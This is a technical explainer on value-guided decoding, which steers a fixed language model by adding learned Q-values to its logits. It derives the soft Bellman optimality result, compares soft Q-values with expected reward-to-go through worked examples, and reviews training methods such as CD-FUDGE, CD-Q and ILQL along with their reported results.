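# Steering a fixed language model by adding learned Q-values to its logits

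## What value-guided decoding does and the terms it uses

Value-guided decoding changes what a language model, called the base model, writes without changing the model's weights. A second network, called the value scorer and often much smaller, takes the text so far and estimates how much reward each possible next word will lead to. The software adds these estimates to the base model's scores for the next word and samples from the result. The reward can be based on anything that a program or a trained judge can score, such as whether a calculation is correct or how polite a reply is. The method sits between prompting, which changes only the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

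### From logits to the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a vocabulary that usually runs to tens of thousands of entries. The input at each step is the prefix: the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The output is one raw score per vocabulary entry, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z(v)$ and dividing by the total:

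$$p(v) = \frac{\exp z(v)}{\sum_u \exp z(u)}$$

The software draws a token with these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. Logits therefore equal log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token but depends on the prefix.

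Adding any number to a logit before the softmax steers the text, and the number doesn't have to come from a network. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) count which tokens mark a given style, such as politeness, in labelled text. They then add a fixed bonus to the strongest markers among the model's likely next tokens. Their table of markers stays the same regardless of the preceding text. A value scorer instead forecasts how the whole text will turn out if a given token comes next. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) give a small example of the difference. When steering towards the topic of space, their system wrote about a "mysterious ship" although "ship" was not on its list of space words. The phrase leads easily to a mention of "Earth", which was on the list.

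### Text generation as a decision problem

Researchers define such a forecast using the Markov decision process from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to gain later reward. The process has states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) applies it to text. The state is the prefix, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the next state is the prefix with the token appended. The reward is zero until the end-of-sequence token, when a reward function scores the complete response. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

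A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A language model is already a policy, and steering replaces the base model's policy with a nearby one.

In mathematics, a program can determine the final reward by checking the answer. In open conversation, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of responses to give a response a numerical score. The reward model scores a finished response, whereas the value scorer estimates how a partial response is likely to turn out.

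Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common practice of treating a whole completion as one action, with no transitions. This is often enough for fine-tuning on complete answers, but steering acts at every token, so it needs the token-by-token description.

The value of a prefix is the average final reward when a stated policy completes the text. The Q-value of a token at a prefix is the same average after that token has been appended. Since appending a token has only one possible outcome, the token's Q-value equals the value of the longer prefix. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) relies on this equality. Its scorer takes a text and returns a single number, which is easier to learn than a separate output for every vocabulary entry, but it must run once for each candidate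 token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) makes the usual compromise of evaluating only the candidates that the base model ranks highest.

"Some stated policy" hides a real choice. Han and colleagues let the base model finish the text and take the plain average of the reward, a quantity known as the expected reward-to-go. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use the soft Q-value:

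$$Q_{\text{soft}}(\text{prefix}, \text{token}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(\text{reward}/\beta) \mid \text{prefix}, \text{token}\right]$$

The soft Q-value also averages over the base model's completions, but it gives more weight to those with high reward, and the positive number beta controls how much. Suppose that after a certain token half the completions receive a reward of 1 and half receive 0. The expected reward-to-go is 0.5, while the soft Q-value is 0.62 when beta is 1 and 0.93 when beta is 0.1. A value above 0.5 makes sense if steering continues after this token, because later guidance will push the text towards the completions with reward 1. Deciding which of the two quantities belongs in the decoding rule requires a proof.

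### The objective and the decoding rule

Always taking the token with the highest Q-value would optimize for reward alone. Korbak and Perez (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when reward is the only goal, the distribution collapses. For example, a model optimized only for courtesy would write the most courteous sentence it could produce, whatever the question. A learned reward model also at best approximates what people want, so its highest scores may be unreliable.

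The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), defined for a steered distribution $\pi$ and a base distribution $\pi_{\text{base}}$ as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the steered one puts weight on text that the base model finds unlikely. The KL-regularized objective is then to choose the policy that maximizes

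$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{reward}] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Beta sets the penalty for drifting from the base model. A larger beta keeps the text closer to what the base model would have written, which leaves less room to increase the reward. Korbak and Perez interpret the same formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

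Value-guided decoding pursues this objective with a rule of one line:

$$\text{new score}(\text{token}) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}) + \frac{Q(\text{prefix}, \text{token})}{\beta}$$

The softmax of the new scores gives the steered probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying each base probability by $\exp(Q/\beta)$ and rescaling the products to sum to one. The factor $1/\beta$ is the guidance strength. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents the same form, with a weight in place of $1/\beta$, as common to a family of methods. Notation varies between papers. Zhou and colleagues write $\eta$ for $\beta$, while Han and colleagues use $\beta$ for the guidance strength, which is $1/\beta$ in the notation used here.

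### One step with three tokens

This example uses invented numbers. A customer has asked for a late refund, and the reply so far is "We". Only three continuations are possible. The reward is 1 if a judge rates the finished reply courteous and 0 if not.

| Next token | Base probability | Q-value | Weak guidance (1/beta = 1) | Strong guidance (1/beta = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
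| will | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| understand | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

For weak guidance, the base log-probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Adding the Q-values gives −0.31, −0.70 and −1.40. Exponentiating these gives 0.733, 0.495 and 0.246, and dividing each by their sum, 1.473, gives the fourth column. "Cannot" is still the most likely. With strong guidance, the additions are 2, 5 and 9, and the probability of "understand" rises from 0.1 to more than 0.9.

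The same example shows how beta weighs the Q-value against the KL divergence. The average Q-value of the next token is 0.36 under the base model, 0.42 under weak guidance and 0.88 under strong guidance. The KL divergence at this step is 0, 0.03 and 2.00, respectively. When beta is 1, subtracting the divergence from the average Q-value gives 0.39 for weak guidance and −1.12 for strong guidance, so weak guidance scores higher. When beta is 0.1, only a tenth of the divergence is subtracted, and strong guidance scores higher, at 0.68 against 0.41. The example keeps the Q-values fixed so that only the strength of guidance varies, but true soft Q-values would also change with beta.

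Adding 5 to all three Q-values under weak guidance multiplies every product by the same factor, $e^5$ or about 148. Their total grows by that factor too, so the probabilities don't change. Only the differences between Q-values at the same prefix affect the steering. A value scorer's estimate of how well the reply is going overall can therefore be badly wrong, and the scorer will still steer the reply correctly if the differences between tokens are right. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) add the Q-value minus the value of the current prefix. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so this gives the same probabilities as adding the Q-value alone.

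### Why steer instead of fine-tune

The most practical reason is that the rule needs only the base model's token probabilities, not access to its internals. It can't be used with a service that returns only finished text. Han and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had not released, to improve its calls to a home-search tool. They collected 8,000 queries with the model's responses and trained a one-billion-parameter scorer on whether each attempt had succeeded. At each step, they combined the scorer's values with the five highest next-token scores that OpenAI's interface returned. With one worked example in the prompt, the success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.5%. With no example, it rose from 17.4% to 27.9%, so the scorer did not make up for the missing example.

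Steering also lets users adjust its strength after training. Han and colleagues trained a scorer on response length and found that the average number of words fell steadily as they increased the guidance strength. Fine-tuning with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm would have required a new training run for each setting. Soft Q-values complicate this because they depend on beta, so Zhou and colleagues train their network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards under the base model, from which they can compute the soft Q-value for any beta.

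Value-guided decoding can also combine several rewards. Han and colleagues trained separate scorers for three qualities of a summary (faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas, and brevity) and combined them only when generating the summary. For expected reward-to-go, a weighted sum of scorers is exactly the scorer for the weighted sum of rewards, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Adding soft Q-values is in general only an approximation, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials does not split up in this way.

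The drawback of value-guided decoding is that it runs a second network at every token, which a fine-tuned model doesn't need. But the second network can be small. Zhou and colleagues guided a 70-billion-parameter model with a one-billion-parameter value scorer.

### Where the method came from

The rule predates its reinforcement-learning justification. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a small language model to write with either a wanted or an unwanted attribute. For each possible next token, they applied Bayes' rule to the small model's two predictions to estimate the probability that the text up to and including that token had the wanted attribute. They raised this probability to a power that set the guidance strength, then multiplied the large model's probability for the token by the result. Yang and Klein instead trained a classifier on prefixes to predict whether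 the finished text would have the attribute. Their method is the rule above with beta equal to 1 and the logarithm of the predicted probability as the Q-value. Snell and colleagues argued that such classifiers improve on their training data by only a single step. They used offline Q-learning, which updates the estimate for each token from the estimates for later tokens, using a fixed collection of text with rewards. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, first circulated in 2023, related the classifier approach and a Q-learning variant to one KL-regularized objective. Han and colleagues independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

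### Are the logits Q-values too?

The rule adds a Q-value, divided by beta, to a log-probability to produce new logits. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that a language model's original logits are themselves always the optimal soft Q-values for some reward function in the token-level decision problem. Given any logits, one can work backwards to a reward that would make them optimal, but Rafailov and colleagues concede that this reward may not be well behaved. They also note that adding the same constant to every logit at a prefix leaves the token probabilities unchanged, just as raising every Q-value by 5 did in the three-token example.

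So the claim can be true of every language model, yet we may learn little from it about any particular one. It is harder to determine whether a base model's logits already contain estimates of a reward people care about, such as one for a correct proof or a safe reply. If they do, a separately trained value scorer should add little for that reward. If a scorer adds a lot, either the logits lacked the information or ordinary sampling failed to use it.

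## Theory: when adding Q-values to logits gives the best policy

The decoding rule can use either soft Q-values or the expected reward-to-go. With exact values, adding soft Q-values to the logits gives the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective over whole texts. Adding the expected reward-to-go only optimizes each token as if guidance will not affect any later ones. The proof for soft Q-values starts with a single token and then works backwards from the end of the text to the prompt.

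### The best distribution for one token

Let $s$ be a prefix, $a$ a possible next token and $sa$ the prefix with that token appended. Suppose for now that we know a Q-value $Q(s,a)$ for every token. The task at this prefix is to choose probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

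The candidate solution is the decoding rule, written with its normalizing constant $Z(s)$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $Q(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$. When we substitute this into the objective, the base probabilities cancel and two terms remain:

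$$\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer and its score is $\beta\log Z(s)$. In the refund example, the products summed to 1.473 when $\beta$ was 1, so weak guidance scored $\log 1.473 \approx 0.39$.

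The quantity $\beta\log Z(s)$ lies between the average Q-value under the base model and the highest Q-value. It approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the highest as $\beta$ shrinks.

### Working back from the last token

In a longer text, the choice of one token also affects which prefixes come later. The KL penalty can still be split by token. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the divergence over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts sampled from the steered policy.

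At a prefix with only one token left to write, each token's Q-value is simply the reward of the finished text. The one-token argument gives the best probabilities and the best achievable score, $\beta\log Z(s)$. That score is the value of the prefix, and so it is also the Q-value of the token that led there. We can now solve the prefixes one token earlier, and repeat until we reach the prompt:

$$V(s) = \text{reward}(s) \quad \text{if } s \text{ is finished}$$

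$$Q(s,a) = V(sa), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta) \quad \text{otherwise}$$

These are the soft Bellman equations, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a classical result. They replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Each choice is the best one, given that all later choices are also the best, so no other policy can score higher over the whole text.

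### Why only the base model's completions matter

Computing values this way seems to require the steered policy at every later step. For text it doesn't. Dividing the equation for $V(s)$ by beta and exponentiating gives

$$\exp(V(s)/\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{base}}\big[\exp(V(sa)/\beta)\big]$$

The exponentiated value of a prefix is thus a plain average, under the base model, of the same quantity one token later. That quantity is in turn an average over the token after it. Substituting repeatedly until the text ends leaves a single average over complete texts, and taking the logarithm gives

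$$Q(s,a) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[\exp(\text{reward}/\beta) \mid s, a\big]$$

This formula gives the soft Q-value, which is the best achievable score after token $a$, including the KL penalty, but it averages over text that the unsteered base model would write.

The simplification requires deterministic transitions. Suppose that after some token a coin toss, which the policy can't influence, sets the reward to 1 or 0. The true Q-value is 0.5 for any beta, but the formula gives 0.93 at beta = 0.1, as if guidance could bias the coin. The error arises because the formula averages the exponentials of the next values before taking the log, while the true Q-value under random transitions is the average of the values themselves. Within a single reply, the simplification holds because the only randomness comes from sampling tokens, which guidance controls. A conversation in which a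 user answers halfway through would need the longer recursion.

### Sampling from the tilted distribution

Since $Z(s) = \exp(V(s)/\beta)$, we can rewrite the decoding rule as

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\exp\left(\frac{V(sa) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

The probability of a complete text $y$ is the product of these terms. The value added at one step is subtracted at the next, so only the final reward and the value of the prompt $x$ remain:

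$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(\text{reward}(y)/\beta)}{\exp(V(x)/\beta)}$$

This is the tilted distribution, which is the base model's distribution over whole texts reweighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. Sampling one token at a time with exact soft Q-values therefore produces texts from exactly this distribution.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, compare this with a method that needs no value scorer. It draws a complete answer from the base model, accepts it with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and retries after each rejection. This is also exact, but the number of attempts grows with the largest ratio between an answer's tilted and base probabilities. Even if tilting at most doubles the probability of any single token, it can multiply the probability of a 20-token answer by more than a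 million. Tokenwise sampling avoids these repeated attempts once the values are known, but Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing the true values is usually intractable and that small errors in learned values can build up over a long text.

They also give the cost of using any other policy. Writing $J(\pi)$ for expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the base model,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

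This is the one-token identity applied to whole texts. Maximizing the objective and sampling accurately from the tilted distribution are therefore the same problem.

Even with perfect Q-values, common decoding settings mean the sampled policy is no longer exactly the best one, because the theorem covers the policy before those settings change it. For their mathematics tests, Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens the token probabilities, and kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

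### Conditioning on a yes/no property

The cancellation in the last proof also works for any non-negative weight $w(y)$ on finished texts, not just exponentials of a reward. Suppose $W(s)$ is the average weight of the base model's completions of $s$. If we add $\log W(sa)$ to the base log-probability of each next token $a$ and sample from the result, we get complete texts with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,w(y)$. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call $W$ the optimal twist function in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, and use learned versions of it to decide which partial texts to copy and which to drop.

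For a yes/no property, such as being formal, the weight is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if not. The average weight $W(sa)$ is then the probability that the base model's completion will have the property, which is what Yang and Klein's classifier estimates. They derive the rule from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(a \mid s, \text{property}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,P(\text{property} \mid s, a)$$

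With an exact classifier, the result is the base model's distribution conditioned on the property. Texts without the property get probability zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. Among distributions that produce only texts with the property, this one has the lowest KL divergence from the base model. That divergence is $\log(1/P(\text{property}))$, or about 3.0 for a property that 5% of the base model's texts have.

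In practice, the classifier is approximate, and Yang and Klein consider only the 200 tokens the base model ranks highest. When completing Shakespeare's couplets, they also add the log-probabilities from separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. The sum is exact only if these three properties are independent among the base model's completions after a given token, and they assume this is roughly true.

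They chose not to strengthen the guidance by multiplying the classifier's outputs by a constant, because this departs from Bayes' theorem. Krause and colleagues raise the scores to a power, which has the same drawback. If each score is $W(sa)^k$, with $k$ other than 1, the normalizing constant at $s$ is generally no longer $W(s)^k$, so the terms stop cancelling between steps.

The soft Q-value is closely related to this rule when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If $p$ is the base model's probability of success after a token, the soft rule multiplies that token's base probability by

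$$\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta) = 1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$$

At beta = 0.1, a successful text gets about 22,000 times the weight of a failed one, so the soft rule almost conditions on success. As beta approaches zero, it becomes Yang and Klein's rule, provided success is possible. The expected reward-to-go is $p$, the quantity Yang and Klein's classifier estimates, but Mudgal and colleagues add $p/\beta$ to the logits, while Yang and Klein add $\log p$. The table compares how much each score changes when a token's chance of success doubles.

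| Score added to the base log-probability | Used by | Factor when $p$ rises from 0.05 to 0.10 | Factor when $p$ rises from 0.40 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-value / beta, with beta = 0.1 | Zhou and colleagues | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Log-probability of the property | Yang and Klein | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected reward-to-go / beta, with beta = 0.1 | Mudgal and colleagues | 1.6 | 55 |

At this strength, the expected-reward rule gives too little weight to differences between tokens that are unlikely to succeed and far too much to differences between tokens that are already likely to succeed.

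Zhao and colleagues note that the expected reward-to-go is computed with the same kind of average as the optimal twist function, but the quantity being averaged is different. If a scorer predicts the average of $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, the logarithm of its output gives the soft rule. Predicting the average reward instead discards the information about how the rewards are spread.

The order of averaging and taking logarithms also matters when the reward is a log-probability, as it is for helpfulness and harmlessness in Mudgal and colleagues' work. Suppose half the completions after a token have a 0.99 probability of being safe and the other half have a 0.01 probability. At beta = 1, the soft Q-value is the logarithm of the average probability, −0.69. The expected reward-to-go is the average of the logarithms, −2.31, which is much lower because the logarithm of 0.01 is −4.61.

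### A tree where the two rules disagree

Zhou and colleagues use a small tree to show how far the expected-reward rule can fall short. The first choice is between a left and a right branch. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. In the right branch, the base model makes another choice that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is 0.05.

At beta = 0.1, the soft Q-value of the left branch is still 0.1 because its reward is certain. For the right branch it is

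$$0.1 \times \log(0.05\,e^{10} + 0.95) \approx 0.70$$

Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either branch. Under the expected-reward rule, the left and right branches have weights of $e^{1} = 2.72$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, so the policy goes left 62% of the time. Under the soft rule, the weights are 2.72 and about 1,102, so it goes left 0.25% of the time.

Reweighting the three complete texts directly gives the same answer as the soft rule. Their base probabilities are 0.5 for the left branch, 0.025 for the right branch with reward 1 and 0.475 for the right branch with reward 0. Multiplying each by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ gives 1.36, 550.7 and 0.475, and the left branch's share of the total is again 0.25%.

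The two rules behave identically once the text is in the right branch. The next choice there determines the reward, so both scores equal that reward, and both rules pick the option with reward 1 with probability 0.999. The expected-reward rule errs only at the first choice, where it scores the right branch too low because the score includes failures that the rule would almost always prevent at the next choice.

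The following figures come from working out the same tree at different strengths, again with equal base probabilities.

| Beta | Goes left, expected-reward rule | Goes left, soft rule | Average reward, expected-reward rule | Average reward, soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 16% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.25% | 0.44 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 99% | almost never | 0.11 | 1.00 |

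Under the expected-reward rule, stronger guidance first raises the average reward and then lowers it. Zhou and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that as beta approaches zero, the expected-reward rule always leads left, for a reward of 0.1, while the soft rule always leads right, for a reward of 1.

Their Theorem 4.2 compares KL divergences in the same limit, but for the soft rule it includes only the first choice. If $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the base model's probabilities of going left and right, the theorem gives $\log(1/p_L)$ for the expected-reward rule and $\log(1/p_R)$ for the soft rule. To get the reward of 1, the soft rule must also pick an option that the base model picks 5% of the time, which adds $\log 20$, or about 3.0. If the two branches are equally likely, the limits over whole texts are 0.69 for the expected-reward rule and 3.69 for the soft rule. The expected-reward rule ends up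 further from the base model only if the base model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

The soft rule's advantage is easier to judge when both policies have the same KL divergence. No policy can have a higher average reward than a tilted distribution with the same divergence, because it would then score higher on the objective that the tilted distribution maximizes. In the tree, the expected-reward rule at beta = 0.1 has a whole-text divergence of 1.16. The soft rule has the same divergence at a beta of about 0.26, where its average reward is 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the expected-reward rule. The gap is much larger when both rules use beta = 0.1, where the soft rule's average reward is 0.997.

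### When guidance is weak

The two rules barely differ in the tree at beta = 1. For large beta, expanding the exponential and the logarithm in the soft Q-value gives

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{reward} \mid s,a] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{base}}[\text{reward} \mid s,a]}{2\beta} + \cdots$$

where the omitted terms shrink at least as fast as $1/\beta^2$. The leading term is the expected reward-to-go. The correction grows with the variance of the final reward, because a wider spread gives later guidance more to choose from. The reward in the right branch has a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. At beta = 10, the correction is about 0.0024, which brings the score from 0.0500 to 0.0524.

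After division by beta, the variance changes a logit by about $\mathrm{Var}/(2\beta^2)$, so doubling beta cuts this change to a quarter. As beta falls and guidance gets stronger, the change can alter which token scores higher. In the tree, the right branch has the higher soft Q-value once beta falls below about 0.73, although the left branch has the higher expected reward-to-go at every beta.

The two rules disagree only because of differences in reward variance between tokens at the same prefix. If the final rewards after every token followed normal distributions with the same variance, the rules would agree at any strength. They disagree most when one token reliably leads to a mediocre result and another rarely leads to an excellent one.

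### What the Controlled Decoding theorem proves

The tree doesn't contradict Theorem 2.1 of Mudgal and colleagues, which concerns a different objective. Let $Q_{\text{base}}(s,a)$ be the expected reward-to-go after token $a$, and $V_{\text{base}}(s)$ the same average at the prefix $s$. In the notation used here, they choose the next-token distribution at each prefix to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_{\text{base}}(s,a)] - V_{\text{base}}(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

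The value $V_{\text{base}}(s)$ is the same for every token, so this is the one-token problem with $Q_{\text{base}}$ in place of $Q$. The unique maximizer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q_{\text{base}}(s,a)/\beta)$, as the theorem states, and the paper's proof uses the same rearrangement of the KL divergence. The paper writes the base model's value as $V^*$, which usually denotes the value under the best policy, so the result is easy to misread.

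With exact values, the expected-reward rule never does worse than the base model on the whole-text objective. The rule maximizes the tokenwise objective at every prefix, and the base model's own next-token distribution scores exactly zero on that objective, so the rule scores at least zero at every prefix. If we add up these scores along the texts that the steered policy writes, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the gain in average reward over the base model minus beta times the whole-text KL divergence. This total therefore can't be negative. In the tree at beta = 0.1, the base model scores 0.075 on the whole-text objective, the expected-reward rule 0.32 and the soft rule 0.63.

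Mudgal and colleagues call their tokenwise formulation "more restrictive" than the sequence-level one that the usual fine-tuning methods use. They nevertheless measure KL divergence over whole responses in their experiments, which they acknowledge favours fine-tuning methods that optimize the whole-response trade-off directly.

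## How the value function is learned and applied

The proofs assume exact values. In practice, a value scorer must learn them from texts that receive a single reward at the end, and its training data contains only a tiny fraction of the possible prefixes. Training recipes differ in where the prefixes come from and what number the scorer learns to predict for each one.

### Regression on finished samples

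The simplest recipe uses complete responses from the base model. For each training prompt, the base model writes a response $y$, and the reward function scores it. That one reward becomes the target at every prefix of the response. Mudgal and colleagues call this CD-FUDGE, after Yang and Klein's method, and minimize the squared error

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V_\theta(s_t) - \text{reward}(y)\big)^2$$

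where $s_t$ is the prefix after $t$ tokens and $V_\theta$ is the scorer's estimate.

The reward from one completion rarely equals the expected reward-to-go, so a single target is usually wrong. These errors cancel over many samples because the average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean of the targets. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the sampled gradient equals, on average, the gradient that the true values would give, and conclude that gradient descent converges to the same solution. Their theorem assumes that the loss has no poor local minima, which is hard to verify for a large network.

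Yang and Klein's classifier is trained the same way, but with yes/no labels and the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ when the text has the property and $-\log(1-p)$ when it doesn't. This loss is also smallest when $p$ equals the true average. In both cases, the average depends on who wrote the training text. A scorer trained on human writing estimates how a person would finish the prefix, so the guarantee for CD-FUDGE holds only if the base model wrote the responses.

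The weakness of this recipe is that its training signal is noisy, because all 500 prefixes of a 500-token answer share one label, although most of the tokens had little influence on it. Distinguishing a token with a 50% chance of success from one with a 55% chance, at two standard errors, takes about 800 completions per token. No training set has that many for one prefix, so the network has to generalize from similar prefixes.

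### Bootstrapping from the next token

Mudgal and colleagues' second recipe, CD-Q, replaces the noisy final reward with the scorer's own estimates one token later:

$$\text{target}(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,V_\theta(sa)$$

For a finished text, the target is the reward itself. Before that, the target comes from the network's current estimates, a method called bootstrapping. Each update treats this target as a fixed number, even though the network being trained produces it. The reward enters at the last token, and repeated updates carry it back towards the prompt.

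The sum weights every token in the vocabulary by its base probability, so the training texts can come from any source. If a human writer chose a rare word at some prefix, the target still averages over the base model's distribution for the next token. An existing collection of scored texts is therefore enough, although training also needs the base model's probabilities at every prefix. The exact expected reward-to-go satisfies the equation, so CD-Q is trained toward the same values as CD-FUDGE.

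CD-Q may not converge to the correct values. Mudgal and colleagues present both variants as provably correct in their abstract and introduction, but their convergence proof covers only CD-FUDGE. For CD-Q, they cite a result about a modified procedure. CD-Q's training targets change whenever the network does, so an error at one prefix can spread to earlier ones. However, these targets are less noisy than CD-FUDGE's. When Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's. Han and colleagues combine the two approaches using TD(λ), whose targets blend the final reward with the scorer's later estimates.

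### ILQL

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), the method of Snell and colleagues, learns from a fixed collection of scored text. It needs neither new samples nor base-model probabilities while the scorer trains. The scorer is a transformer with several small output networks, or heads. A Q head gives a value for every possible next token, and a V head gives a single value for the prefix. (There are two Q heads, and training uses the lower of their two estimates to limit overestimation.)

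The Q head learns by ordinary squared error. Its target for the token that the writer chose is any immediate reward plus 0.99 times the V head's value for the next prefix. The V head learns from the Q-value of the chosen token, but with a lopsided loss. Writing $u$ for the Q-value minus the V head's estimate, the loss is

$$L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

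The minimizer is a statistic called the expectile. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the plain average. At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss weights estimates that are too low nine times as heavily as estimates that are too high. If half the tokens chosen at a prefix have a Q-value of 1 and half have 0, the V head then settles at 0.9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the V head's value approaches the best Q-value among the tokens that the dataset contains at that prefix. Like the soft Q-value, ILQL's estimates therefore assume good choices later in the text, but the degree of optimism depends on $\tau$ instead of beta, and there is no penalty for KL divergence.

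Using separate Q and V heads distinguishes the effect of the model's choices from the effect of luck. In a conversation, the other speaker's reply is random, and training the Q head with squared error makes it average over the possible replies. Only the V head's estimates are optimistic, and only about tokens that the steered model can choose. This avoids the error in the coin-toss example, where the formula treated a random outcome as if guidance could control it.

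The dataset shows only one chosen token at each position, so the Q head's values for the other tokens could be almost anything. If one of them were far too high, guidance would favour that token without any evidence from the data that it is good. Snell and colleagues therefore add a conservatism term, $\alpha$ times the cross-entropy loss of a softmax over the Q-values, which raises the Q-value of the token in the data relative to all others. They set $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1, depending on the task. Trained on this term alone, the Q head would become a language model of the dataset. A large $\alpha$ can therefore make guidance favour tokens because they are common in the data, even if they earn no extra reward.

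They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the same data and used it as the base model for decoding. They subtracted the V head's value from the Q-value, multiplied the difference by the guidance strength, and added the result to the base model's logits. The table gives average rewards; higher is better.

| Task and reward | Fine-tuning on all data | Fine-tuning on the best data | Single-step values | ILQL |
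|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an image | −5.25 | −5.07 | −5.14 | −5.21 |
| Same, with a penalty for yes/no answers | −10.85 | −7.48 | −5.91 | −5.57 |
| Same, with a penalty for any uninformative answer | −15.16 | −9.13 | −7.63 | −6.57 |
| Reddit comments, toxicity | −3.51 | −0.74 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reddit comments, upvotes | 4.87 | 7.06 | 6.23 | 9.83 |
| Wordle, from human games | −2.61 | −2.38 | −2.23 | −2.13 |

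In the image task, the model loses a point for each turn until a second model can identify a hidden image from the dialogue. The penalties subtract two points whenever the other speaker gives an unwanted kind of answer. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the model loses a point for each wrong guess. The upvote scores are a classifier's predictions, not real votes.

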